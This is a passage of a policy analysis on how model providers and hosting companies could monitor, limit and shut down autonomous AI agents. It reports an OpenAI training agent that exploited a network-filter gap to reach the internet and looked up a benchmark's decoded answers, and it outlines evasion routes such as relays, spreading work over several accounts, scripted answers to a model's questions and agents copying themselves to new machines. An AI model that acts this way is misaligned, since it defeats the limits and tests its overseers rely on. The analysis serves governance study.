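Passi and Singh, who don't sell an agent, are also sceptical of approval prompts. Their primer for Data & Society, a research institute, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. They argue that to oversee an agent, a person must know enough about what it can do, see enough of what it is doing, have meaningful control over it, and be able to intervene in time. Prompts and pause buttons often provide little more than the chance to intervene, and a person who can't tell what the agent has done doesn't know when to pause it.

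Passi and Singh think better agents may make this harder. People become complacent about a system that nearly always works, so they are less likely to catch the rare failure. The user who clicked "approve" may then take the blame for a mistake they had no realistic way of seeing. Passi and Singh call this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. One example they give of the attitude they criticise is OpenAI's 2025 announcement of ChatGPT's agent mode, which assured users that they were always in control. Their evidence is qualitative. Scientific work also has unusually strict standards about how people reach a result, so other users may need less insight into an agent's steps.

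Passi and Singh agree with Anthropic that a person should not have to approve every action and that people should be able to inspect and redirect agents. They disagree about how much friction to add and who should be responsible for oversight. Passi and Singh want companies that build agents to include stopping points, and organisations that use agents to give overseers time, training, authority and access to incident records. Anthropic gives product developers similar advice but warns lawmakers against prescribing particular forms of human involvement.

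A provider could not enforce either standard through an ordinary API, because it can't see whether the person overseeing the agent understands it, has time to watch it or has the authority to stop it. A law setting such a standard would have to bind the customer, and the provider could at most supply records.

### Rate limits

A provider can enforce a rate limit without relying on what the customer says, because it counts requests and tokens itself. When an account exceeds its allowance, the API returns an error and the scaffold tries again later. As of May 2026, according to Ansari, Anthropic allowed its lowest paid tier 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens per minute, and its highest standard tier 4,000 requests and up to 10 million tokens.

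The effect on the 200-turn agent depends on how the provider counts repeated text. At three turns per minute, the agent adds about 3,000 new tokens per minute. If the provider counts only new tokens and not cached text, the agent uses a tenth of the lowest allowance, so a customer could run ten of them at once. If the provider also counts every repeated token, the agent has to slow down from about the sixth turn. From turn 27, each request exceeds the allowance for a whole minute, so the run would stall until the scaffold shortened the history.

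On the highest tier, the limit of 4,000 requests would allow more than 1,300 such agents at once. Rate limits therefore restrict how much work a customer can do per minute far more than how long an agent can run unsupervised. An agent that takes one step every ten minutes for a month stays under any limit loose enough for an ordinary business to operate.

O'Brien and colleagues described a hypothetical case in which a company uses a rate limit against agents. The company first raises the number of prompts that customers can send per hour. Auto-GPT-style programs, an early kind of agent, no longer have to stop several minutes into each hour, so they become practical and spread quickly. Journalists then discover that political groups are using them to destabilise a small country's government, and other agents are found stealing trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old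 limit for everyone except customers it had already approved as critical to safety, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the attackers.

Because of a few attackers, every ordinary customer in this scenario goes back to the old limit for months, and their agents would again stop several minutes into each hour. The exemptions help only customers the company approved before the crisis. The company also learns of the problem from the press, as OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents had attacked it. The scenario doesn't include anything that would stop the attackers from spreading their work over several accounts, the obvious way around a per-account limit.

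In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because demand for its GPT-6 Astra model was straining its systems, even though it had increased its available computing power 9.5-fold since 2023 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups as ‘unprecedented’ demand*). The decision had nothing to do with safety, but it shows that a provider can turn away new customers at short notice, even for its most expensive plan.

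### Strong capabilities for vetted customers

A provider can also limit what an agent can do without limiting how long it runs. It can offer a model only to approved customers, or offer it to everyone but refuse certain kinds of help to customers without approval. Ansari reports that Google's cloud requires customers to explicitly accept special terms before they can use designated models, including Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and has procedures for revoking access. This is weaker than vetting because the provider learns little about who the customer is, but it gives the provider a list of users and a contractual basis for removing them.

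A provider needs a filter to refuse certain kinds of help, and the large companies' filters work differently. Amazon sells a filtering layer that customers configure. Google lets customers set thresholds for four categories of harm, but also has some filters that they can't change. OpenAI offers a free moderation service that the customer's program has to call. Anthropic filters on its own servers and notifies the scaffold when a response stopped because of a refusal. A provider could therefore comply with a law that merely required "output filtering" by offering a service that a dishonest customer's scaffold never calls.

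Vetting customers helps when the text of a request doesn't show whether its purpose is legitimate. A professional security tester and a thief may send identical requests, and a filter that checks only the text will either block both or allow both. A provider that has already vetted the tester can allow the tester's requests. Vetting is also fairly hard to fake, although a thief can steal an approved customer's key and an approved customer can give someone else access.

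Vetting customers does little to stop an agent that misbehaves on behalf of a respectable customer. It also favours organisations with compliance departments. Independent researchers, small security firms and maintainers of free software may have good reasons to use the strongest models but find those reasons much harder to prove.

### Training the model to stop and ask

Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous and encourages other developers to do the same with their models. When Claude asks one, the scaffold receives a reply with a question and no tool call, which normally ends the agent's loop. The provider doesn't need to link requests into sessions or identify the customer for this to work, and the model keeps the behaviour when a cloud company resells it.

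The model's judgement determines when it stops to ask a question. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, the questions are mostly about getting the task right. Claude stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases), and in 12% of cases to ask for passwords, keys or access that it lacked. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks.

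A scaffold can answer the model's question automatically, just as it can send a message to reset the cap's counter. The model may ask again or decline to continue, so the question is slightly harder to evade than the cap. Customers who can retrain a model can evade the question more thoroughly. Ansari cites research showing that further training can remove a model's safety behaviour, and distinguishes that behaviour from controls that run outside the model, such as a separate classifier or a per-account limit, which retraining leaves in place.

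Training can also fail to limit an agent that the provider itself is running. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run reached the public internet, which it was not supposed to be able to access. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) summarises the company's report. The agent had to find information about a specific person using a tool that searched a stored copy of the web. When the tool returned irrelevant results, the agent wrote code to query other search engines, but those requests failed. It guessed that the task came from BrowseComp, a public test of web research, and searched the test's decoded questions for an answer. It also found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and used it to reach a public chatbot.

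The training system correctly penalised this behaviour, but OpenAI decided not to resume training that model, which suggests that it didn't trust the penalty to remove the problem. Because the model was still in training, the case is weak evidence of how often released models ignore their limits. It is still a reason to combine training a model to stop with a control that the model can't bypass by persuasion or by searching for a workaround.

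A model that often stops to ask questions would disrupt unattended work the most. A company that processes invoices overnight has nobody there to answer, and a question at the wrong point could hold up thousands of routine tasks.

### Suspending an account

Providers usually respond to a customer who breaks the rules by suspending the account. Ansari describes Anthropic's policy as escalating from slowing an account down to suspending it and then terminating it. Once an account is suspended, every request from it fails, whatever scaffold sends it, and the customer can't prevent this by labelling messages differently.

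A ban applies to an account, so the person behind it may return by opening another account or using resold access. Ansari lists misuse spread over many accounts as one of the threats from users. The effectiveness of a suspension therefore depends on the identity checks at sign-up. Resale weakens it further because the provider's customer is then the reseller. Banned users can also switch to another company's model or to one with public weights.

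Suspending an account can harm honest customers. If a provider suspends a company's account because one of its thousands of users ran a malicious agent, all of them lose the service. Cutting off an agent halfway through a job can also do damage, for example when it has moved half of a database to a new system. A provider that reads the transcript might choose a better moment, but an automatic suspension could happen at any point. Slowing an account down before suspending it gives an honest customer time to explain.

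### Withdrawing a model, and OpenAI's September pause

A provider can withdraw a model from all customers when the model itself is the problem. This requires no judgement about individual customers, and nobody can get around it by deception, but it breaks all the legitimate work that depends on the model. For ordinary retirements, OpenAI gives notice by email and on a public page so that customers have time to switch. In an emergency, it would have to skip the notice.

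O'Brien and colleagues advise companies to write possible restrictions into contracts and to agree on fallback systems with customers beforehand. They also expect companies to hesitate, since withdrawing a model carries legal and reputational risks and may send customers to a less careful competitor.

OpenAI's response to the incident of 20 September looks like a narrower form of withdrawal. It stopped the affected training run, then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had run further attack tests. Read literally, the pause covers customers' agents, since any agent that calls tools through the API uses inference with tool use.

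The available evidence suggests that OpenAI's pause covered only its own work. Neither the IANS report nor the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) mentions customers losing access, and the Los Angeles Times describes the decision as a halt to training. It quotes OpenAI as saying it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI expected to pause again as new problems emerged, and this was its second halt to model development in three months.

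Records of technical faults offer further, weaker evidence. Pingoru's *Degraded performance in GPT-6.1 Sol Work mode* (2026) logged a problem on 13 October in Codex and ChatGPT Work, both running GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), on the company's own status page, listed a fault with the same model in the API on 27 October. Customers were therefore running agents on a recent OpenAI model within weeks of the pause. This doesn't settle what happened in late September, because the pause may have ended before these faults, or GPT-6.1 Sol may not have been one of the "most capable models".

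If the pause did leave customers unaffected, OpenAI treated the danger as a problem with its own test environments, where a faulty filter had let an agent out. That is a defensible reading of the incident, but OpenAI had much more control over those environments than it has over a customer's machine, and the same model in a customer's scaffold might face no network filter at all. Switching off tool use for paying customers would also have cost OpenAI far more than delaying its own research. It is technically possible for a provider to do this by rejecting requests that include a tool list while still answering ordinary questions. This would keep chatbots running that a full withdrawal of the model would take down.

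### How ready these controls are

Of the twenty mechanisms Ansari published in September 2026, six monitor what a system does, seven verify that the monitoring is accurate, and seven enforce limits. The seven that enforce limits are access control, output filtering, limits on where a model runs, rate limits, permissions for agents' actions, isolated environments for tools, and an off-switch that includes suspension and withdrawal.

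At least one major provider already sells or operates the technology behind fifteen of the twenty mechanisms (all seven for enforcement, four for monitoring and four for verification). Of the other five, two need integration work, two need years of research, and Ansari considers one, monitoring energy use per request, speculative. The unfinished mechanisms include those that would let an outsider confirm which model produced an answer and from what input, so a regulator would still have to rely on the provider's account. None of the twenty tests whether a person or a program wrote a message.

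A mechanism in production may still fail to stop someone determined. Ansari therefore rates each one against adversaries with low, medium or high resources in four roles: developers, deployers (those who operate the service), users, and people who retrain models. Ansari rates 13 of the 20 mechanisms as adequate against a user with few resources, six against a user with medium resources, and three against a user with the resources of a state.

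Against a state that deploys models itself, 17 of the 20 measures are inadequate and three offer partial protection: hardware that attests to what it is running, signatures on tool calls, and rate limits. The partial rating for rate limits seems generous. Ansari reasons that even a state would need commercial platforms to operate at commercial scale, but a state with enough of its own hardware would not be subject to anyone else's quota.

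The result for states is close to true by definition, because API controls can't bind actors who don't use the API. The decline from 13 to six to three is more useful to a rule-maker, since those users do go through the provider. It suggests an API rule would work reasonably well against careless customers and casual misuse, but poorly against a capable group that wants to stay hidden.

These numbers are largely Ansari's own judgement. The second rater agreed on the readiness of five of the seven mechanisms checked and differed by one step on the other two. The usual measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, is 0.74 if near misses earn partial credit and 0.53 if they don't. Changing a single rating would move the 0.74 figure by about 0.13. Nobody independently checked the ratings of how the mechanisms perform against adversaries, including those behind the finding about states.

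The evidence on products comes from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI documentation as of 22 May 2026, which Ansari searched by keyword but did not read in full. Readers can easily confirm from the companies' own price lists and error messages that enforcement technology exists. How well it would hold up is one author's informed estimate, and a regulator would most want somebody to test the figure for a determined operator of agents.

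## What a hosting provider can see and stop

When a model provider cuts off an agent, a script the agent started to delete files or test stolen passwords can still finish. If the script runs on a rented machine, the hosting provider can stop it by switching the machine off, without the model provider's help. But the host has to know which machine to switch off, and it normally knows little about what its customers' machines are doing.

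### What a host records

Hosts keep records to bill customers, maintain hardware and detect fraud. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, read the privacy policies of large and small providers, interviewed six of them, and sorted the available data into five categories. Their paper concerns companies that train or run the most powerful models, but the last column of the table applies their categories to agents.

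| Data | Examples | Can the customer disguise it? | What it tells the host about an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes, much of it | Who pays, if the details are genuine |
| Billing data | Machine type, hours of use | Hardly at all | How big the machine is and how long it has run |
| Measurements across machines | Power use, traffic between machines | Partly, probably at a cost in speed | Whether many machines are working on one job |
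| Measurements inside a machine | How busy the AI chips and their memory are | Partly, probably at a cost in speed | Whether a model is probably running there |
| Code and data | Programs, files, settings | Hosts don't normally look | Nearly everything, including the scaffold |

A host also carries its customers' traffic. Encryption hides the contents, but the host needs the destination address to deliver the data, and it can measure the size and timing of each exchange. Many encrypted connections also begin by sending the name of the destination site in readable form, so a host could usually tell that a machine was in contact with OpenAI's or Anthropic's API. Heim and colleagues note that hosts meter the data entering and leaving their data centres and sometimes charge for it. Hosts need only a total for billing, though, and one that logged every connection would be storing a lot of sensitive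 information about its customers.

The host and the model provider see different parts of the same action. When an agent trades cryptocurrency, the model provider reads the order, while the host can confirm only that the machine contacted an exchange, and when. An investigator with both sets of records could match them by time.

### What the host cannot or may not read

Encryption protects the transcript on its way to the model provider, but the scaffold keeps a readable copy in the machine's memory and often on its disk. The host of an ordinary virtual machine controls the software underneath the customer's operating system and could copy the memory and disk. Besides what a model provider receives, that copy would contain the scaffold's code, conversations with other companies' models, and the work of every sub-agent on that machine. It could also show whether the messages telling the agent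 to continue came from a script, which a model provider can't determine.

Hosts don't normally make such copies. Heim and colleagues say that hosts look at customers' data only with permission, to keep their systems working, or when the law compels them. They consider routine inspection of customers' code and data unacceptable, even for the most powerful models. A small agent is a weaker reason to inspect, and the US Constitution limits the searches the government can order.

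Confidential computing also removes the host's technical ability to see what a customer is running. The processor keeps the customer's program and data in a protected area that the host's administrators can't read. Nvidia's H100 AI chip and server processors from Intel and AMD have this feature, and hosts increasingly offer it. Heim and colleagues hope it will help regulators, because a customer could use it to prove one fact about a program, such as that a safety test took place, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated these methods in production.

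Such proofs also depend on the customer's cooperation. Someone who wants to hide an agent can run it in the protected area without providing any proof. The host would still know the machine's type, when it runs and its network destinations, and could still switch it off.

### A small server that calls a remote model

Suppose the 200-turn agent from the first section runs on a cheap rented server. Its uploads average 20 kilobytes per second, roughly the data rate of a music stream. The host sees a small, mostly idle machine that contacts a model API three times a minute. A shop's customer-service chatbot or a program that sorts email could look the same.

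A host that analysed the traffic closely could recognise agents somewhat better. The agent's requests grow by roughly 4 kilobytes each time, from about 20 kilobytes to about 800. This steady growth at short intervals, followed by a sudden drop when the scaffold compacts the history, would suggest an agent loop. Compression, several agents on one machine, or a provider that stores the conversation on its own servers would make the pattern less clear. Even a clear pattern wouldn't show what the agent was working on or whether a person was approving its actions.

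A hosting provider can notice some of an agent's actions much more easily than its calls to the model. If an agent sends spam or tries to connect to thousands of addresses in search of vulnerable machines, the host can detect the traffic and respond as it would with any other program. Forwarding a company's confidential email to a stranger is harder to detect because it may add only one or two connections.

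The host knows more if it also sells access to the model, as the large clouds do. Its billing records then show how many tokens the customer used. Depending on the contract, it may also have the text of the prompts and responses, but only because it sells access to the model.

### A rented cluster that runs its own model

A customer who rents a cluster of AI chips to run an open-weight model is easier to notice. The host knows from the order how many AI chips the customer wants, and can measure how heavily they are used. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to keep tens of thousands of chips almost constantly busy, with characteristic traffic between them and little internet traffic. A model in use has to receive requests and send back answers, so its traffic should look different.

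Researchers have trained classifiers to sort AI workloads by such measurements. On a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing cluster, they reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing ten model architectures. Heim and colleagues point out that real customers use more varied hardware and software than the researchers did, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each alarm triggers a report to a regulator.

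Suppose a host has 10,000 workloads, 100 of which break a rule. A classifier that is right 95% of the time about both groups would catch 95 of the 100 and wrongly flag 495 others, so about 84% of its alarms would be false. Detecting agents would also be harder than the task in the study, because an agent and a chatbot can run on the same model and keep the same chips equally busy.

The host can estimate the total amount of computation more reliably:

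operations ≈ number of chips × peak speed × time × average utilisation

Heim and colleagues use this to find customers large enough to train frontier models. They estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 American executive order, would need about 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days, or 5.4 million chip-days. A customer who rents a machine with eight such chips for a month uses 240 chip-days, less than 1/22,000 as much. Eight chips are enough to run many open-weight models and serve several agents at once. The host can see this customer, but a rule with a threshold designed for training would not cover them.

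A provider can also learn something about agents from the amount of computation used, since it limits how many copies of a model can run and how fast. Heim and colleagues suggest that this amount could be a reason for closer oversight if the model is dangerous enough. But a single dangerous agent may need very little computation.

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) examine what they call non-model gains, which are improvements in an AI system's abilities that don't come from a better base model. These gains can come from a better scaffold or from using more computation per task. If extra computation makes a model more dangerous, a cloud company might look for customers whose use suddenly rises. Goemans and colleagues consider this possible in principle for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, where misuse is likely and a lot of computation helps, but they doubt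 that the necessary amount would be unusual enough for a cloud company to notice.

The paper's figures support that doubt. It reports that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, outperformed the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens. A 2.5-fold rise would not stand out from the normal variation between coding agents, which reached a factor of 30 on a single task in tests by Bai and colleagues. A customer whose use rose a hundredfold would stand out, but so would a legitimate security company that had just won a large contract.

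Goemans and colleagues think monitoring would work best if cloud companies combined several signals. For example, a spike in computation and an automated warning about dangerous content might together justify reading selected logs, unless the activity fitted the known business of a verified customer. This is more realistic when the cloud company serves the model itself. When customers run a model on rented hardware, checking content might require better confidential computing, and they question whether monitoring on that scale would be legal or commercially viable. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells cloud services and would bear some of the cost of monitoring. But they recommend further research into cloud monitoring, so their doubts aren't just an argument against regulating Google.

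### Four roles, written for large customers

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for companies that rent out computing power, modelled partly on what banks do against money laundering and what airlines do for security.

| Role | Purpose in the original proposal | What carries over to agents |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and training data from theft | Protect access keys, and keep an agent out of other customers' machines |
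| Record keeper | Log who uses large amounts of computing power | Log who rented a machine and when, and perhaps what it connected to |
| Verifier | Check the customer's identity, the type of work and the amount of computation | Check identity; the other checks help only with models on rented chips |
| Enforcer | Refuse or cut off customers who break the rules | Cut off a customer or a machine, but not a particular model |

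Record keeping carries over best to agents, because it requires no judgement about what a program is doing. Verification carries over worst, because the proposal relies on very few customers being able to afford to train a frontier model. A host can investigate those few in detail and ignore nearly everyone else. Size doesn't help a host find a dangerous agent on a small server, so it would have to check either a huge number of harmless customers or almost nobody.

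Chan and colleagues extend the idea to agents that have no central operator. People can download an agent and run it on a cloud or their own hardware, or combine systems from several companies, each of which sees too little to raise concern. A malicious user might do this to avoid detection. Chan and colleagues suggest that hosts could identify large deployments, which are noticeable because they use a lot of computing power, and ask the customers to prove that they have taken measures such as keeping logs. Large deployments matter because many agents can do more damage than one, but this approach would also miss agents on small servers.

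### Stopping what is already running

Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as highly feasible, and hosts already do it routinely. Shutting down the customer's machines stops the scaffold and any sub-agents or scripts running on those machines. The host doesn't have to understand the agent or know that one is involved.

A hosting provider can disconnect any machine that visibly attacks others, such as one running a model that spreads like a computer worm, even if it doesn't know what software is responsible. But it currently can't find every copy of a particular model without looking at customers' code or data.

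Disconnecting a machine from the network is often better than switching it off, because it stops the agent from reaching a remote model or acting on the outside world but keeps the memory and disk intact for an investigation. A host can also reduce a customer's computing power while it investigates. This would slow an agent that runs an open-weight model on rented chips, but would have little effect on one that spends most of its time waiting for a remote model.

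The host matters most for the second kind of agent, because the customer runs the model and no model provider can refuse the agent's requests. If the scaffold and the model run on separate rented machines, either host can stop the agent, but if they share a machine, only one host can.

A suspension does not stop work that the agent has set up elsewhere, such as a scheduled task in another company's cloud. It may also not fully stop the agent when a model provider runs the agent's loop. With Anthropic's self-hosted sandboxes, for example, the host can shut down the machine that runs the commands, but the customer could connect the loop to another machine.

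Suspending a machine disrupts an honest customer more than refusing a request does. The same server may hold the customer's website or database of its own customers, and an abrupt stop can leave files half written. The host has no transcript to help it choose a better moment to stop the machine.

### Blocking the way to the model

A host could also block a machine's connections to model APIs and leave everything else running. For an agent that depends on a remote model, this has the same effect as a refusal by the model provider. If the host blocked these connections for every customer without permission to run agents, it would also break their chatbots, translation tools and other programs that use remote models, because it can't tell those programs from agents.

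Customers could evade the block fairly easily by sending the requests through a relay, a small server at another company that passes them on. The first host would then see only a connection to an unfamiliar address. Blocking an address can also cut off unrelated websites that share it.

A block by the host adds little if the model provider will refuse the requests itself. It could be more useful against a provider in a country that doesn't enforce the rule. A government can order hosts in its own territory to block an API even when it can't enforce the rule against the API's owner, although the customer can then rent a server abroad.

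### Moving to another host

An agent that calls a remote model is easy to move. The scaffold consists of small files, and because the API stores nothing between requests, the operator needs only a saved copy of the conversation to continue from the last turn. Someone who already has an account with a second host can start a new server, copy the files and resume within minutes. An operator with no backup would lose whatever was on the suspended machine, so suspension does the most harm to people who didn't expect it.

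An operator banned by a host can also keep using the same model from an equivalent machine elsewhere. The model provider sees the same account sending the same conversation from a new address. A ban by the model provider would force the operator to find another account or accept a different model, which may be worse at the task. If the host told the model provider about the suspension, the provider could refuse the requests wherever they came from.

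An agent with the keys to a hosting account could make the move itself by renting a second machine and starting a copy there. Chan and colleagues propose that agents carry identifiers when they deal with outside services, and say this matters when, for example, an agent requests large amounts of computing power. A host that received such a request could ask a person to confirm it before supplying the machine. As with the approvals in the previous section, the host would need a way to check that the answer came from a person.

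A cluster takes longer to replace, mainly because the operator has to find another company with enough free chips. Copying a 700-gigabyte model takes only about nine minutes at 10 gigabits per second, or an hour and a half at one gigabit per second.

Hosts could slow both kinds of customer by sharing information. Heim and colleagues note that companies already exchange records to prevent fraud. They want standard reports across providers so that customers can't avoid a rule by splitting work between hosts. Someone whose bank closes their account faces similar checks at the next bank, but banks are legally required to know who their customers are. Hosts generally have no such duty, so a new email address and payment card may be enough to open another account.

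### Keeping evidence

A host may still have useful evidence when it learns of a problem too late to stop it. Billing records can link a machine to a customer, and connection records can show what the machine contacted. But the billing records may lead to the wrong person if the machine was rented with a stolen card or broken into.

The disk would be far more informative, but a customer can delete a rented server as soon as the agent has finished, and the host may then reuse the storage. If an intrusion were discovered as late as the one in the Australian Medicare case, a request to preserve the disk would be useless unless the customer had kept the server.

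Heim and colleagues compare record keeping by hosts with laws that require telephone and internet companies to keep customer data. They propose that hosts give regulators general usage figures on request and keep more detailed records confidential unless an investigation or court case requires them. The detailed records concern a few large companies, whereas a similar duty covering agents would extend to everyone who rents a server.

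Chan and colleagues object that a handful of companies dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. Governments could abuse the records, and thieves could steal them from a host with poor security. They suggest exploring arrangements in which hosts aren't the only ones holding the logs. This would reduce the risk of abuse by any one company, but it wouldn't reduce the amount of information that hosts collect.

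### American rules on identifying customers

In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a know-your-customer scheme for companies that sell large amounts of computing power, based on the checks banks carry out. On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a much broader draft rule that would make American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of all foreign customers. *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule* (Rapa and Evans, 2024) describes the aim as keeping foreign actors from using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. Cloud companies would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with such activity.

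The identity requirement would cover small agents. According to a law firm's analysis, Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024), it applies to any service, including a free trial, that supplies basic computing resources and lets customers run software of their choosing. A cheap server running a scaffold clearly fits. The reporting requirement would not cover it, because the scaffold doesn't train a model.

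The proposal would do little to limit agents' autonomy even if it took effect. Heim and colleagues explain that the government could order a host to restrict an account, or a whole country, only where foreign customers had shown a pattern of malicious cyber activity. An unsupervised agent doing lawful work would not meet that condition, and neither would an American customer's agent. Heim and colleagues also report criticism that checking every foreign customer would be ineffective against cyber threats and would harm privacy and the competitiveness of American companies. Goemans and colleagues mention a similar objection, that the checks conflict with privacy law.

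The proposal appears to have stalled. It grew out of a consultation that began in September 2021, and BIS (2024) set a deadline of 29 April 2024 for comments on the draft. The AGORA database of AI laws and policies lists it as proposed but not enacted, in an entry titled *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, but the entry relies on a March 2025 copy of the document. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identity requirement rests on a separate order from January 2021.

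In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against exporting certain chips to China and Macau with case-by-case decisions. One condition is that the company receiving the chips must screen its customers so that unauthorised parties can't use the chips remotely.

A much broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been able to rent chips abroad that they could not import, and BIS (2026) said the rule would prevent companies from using remote access to get around the restrictions. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting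 GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that American export controls use for chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that the rule counts linked data centres together, so dividing the work between them doesn't avoid the limit. But the eight-chip machine from the earlier example would provide only about 1% of the threshold, and a small server with no AI chips wouldn't count towards it.

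The rule shows how far a government can push hosts to investigate their customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre serves restricted companies, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm Katten, goes further and says that if the data centre won't answer, the rule presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Data centres that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

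The rule also covers restricted companies that buy computing power through an intermediary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may have to find out who their customers' customers are and how they use the capacity, and that existing contracts may not give them the right to ask. A host trying to find out who was running an agent through a company's account would face the same difficulty. When 750 chips are involved, the operator can afford lawyers and investigators, but the same enquiry would cost far more than a small server earns.

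### Agents without a host

An agent running on a home computer has no hosting provider to regulate, and if it also runs an open-weight model there, it has no model API provider to regulate either. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) gives the example of a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer, running a compressed 27-billion-parameter model. The models such a machine can run are far weaker than those a cluster can run, but they are good enough for some agents.

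These agents are hard to count. An internet scan finds machines that answer incoming connections, so it can detect a copy of OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, that its owner has left reachable on a rented server. It would usually miss the same program on a laptop at home, because home routers usually block unexpected connections. Scans would therefore tend to exaggerate the share of agents that hosts could control.

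Decentralised computing networks, such as Akash and io.net, are less familiar. They let anyone offer or buy computing power, and software matches the two sides. Others, such as Phala Network and Marlin, add the protected hardware described earlier, so the owner of a machine can't see what a customer is running on it. Hu and Rong argue that such systems create two separate problems for a regulator. Sometimes nobody can identify the person responsible for an agent, and sometimes that person is known but can't stop it.

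Their analogy for the second problem is Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that makes cryptocurrency payments harder to trace. A court sentenced one of its founders, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison, but the program kept working. They also describe Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents issue their own cryptocurrency tokens, pay for their own computing and create new agents when their tokens reach a certain market value. Cutting off the owner's money would not stop an agent that earns enough to pay for its own computing.

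The analogy is weaker for agents than Hu and Rong suggest. Thousands of computers each hold a copy of a program on Ethereum, whereas an agent's model runs on particular machines whose owners can unplug them. Protected hardware stops an owner from reading the agent's data, but not from turning off the machine. It is harder to find all the owners, or to act before the agent moves to another owner's machine. An agent on such a network may still depend on a commercial model, in which case the model provider can refuse its requests.

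Hu and Rong also argue that a few fully decentralised agents are enough to cause trouble for regulators, because anyone under pressure from a cloud company can move to a home computer or a decentralised network. This threat is realistic for small agents, but less so for an operator who needs hundreds of advanced chips working closely together, since a decentralised network may not have that many in one place.

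If an agent has neither a host nor a commercial model provider, the services it uses may still be able to refuse it. Chan and colleagues suggest that banks and other services could accept only agents with trusted identifiers, wherever they run. An agent could avoid this by using a website as a human customer would, so services might have to ask for proof of identity before high-risk actions. Chan and colleagues warn that agents may learn to forge identity documents or steal real ones, and that users may feel pressure to choose agents from a few approved companies.

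## How many companies a rule would have to bind

A rule on agents is easier to enforce if it binds only a few companies, because a regulator can then inspect each of them every year. Published market shares suggest that binding three model providers would cover most users. However, the shares regulators quote don't measure agents' traffic, and other companies also sell the same models.

### What the 84% figure measures

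France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, reports in its opinion *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the world's AI agent sector in May 2026. The regulator attributes the figure to Sensor Tower, which estimates app and website use, but cites only a French press article. Fortune's *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (2026) gives Sensor Tower's shares for the end of May as 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and about 10.3% for Claude. These add up to about 84.4%, so the French figure almost certainly comes from the same data.

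The shares measure users. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) defines its "True Audience" share as a measure of unique users across mobile apps and the web. *AI agents*, the English summary of the Autorité de la concurrence's opinion, also presents the 84% in terms of users. The French regulator began with an inquiry into chatbots and uses "AI agents" for what those chatbots have become. The count therefore includes someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe, but not a company whose program sends OpenAI's API a million requests a day, because nobody opens an app or a website.

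Audience share also counts a person who asks a few questions a month the same as an engineer who runs coding agents all day, although the engineer may use over a thousand times as many tokens. Anthropic's share of agent work could therefore be much larger than 10.3%, since much of that work is software engineering and Anthropic is best known for its coding agent.

Sensor Tower's ranking changes when it is based on time instead of users. In the first quarter of 2026, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in AI assistant apps. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, takes the place Claude holds in the ranking by users. This may be partly because Claude's growth came largely from the web, which app time doesn't include. Still, a regulator who picked the top three by time would have to bind a company in China.

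How much the remaining 16% of users matter depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule is meant to prevent accidents among ordinary users, covering 84% of them would be a good start. If it is meant to stop people who want an unsupervised agent, the 84% share is a poor measure of its effect, because those people can move to a company outside the rule. The Autorité de la concurrence notes that people often use several assistants in parallel, which means many of them already have an account elsewhere.

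### How the AI Agent Index chose its 30 agents

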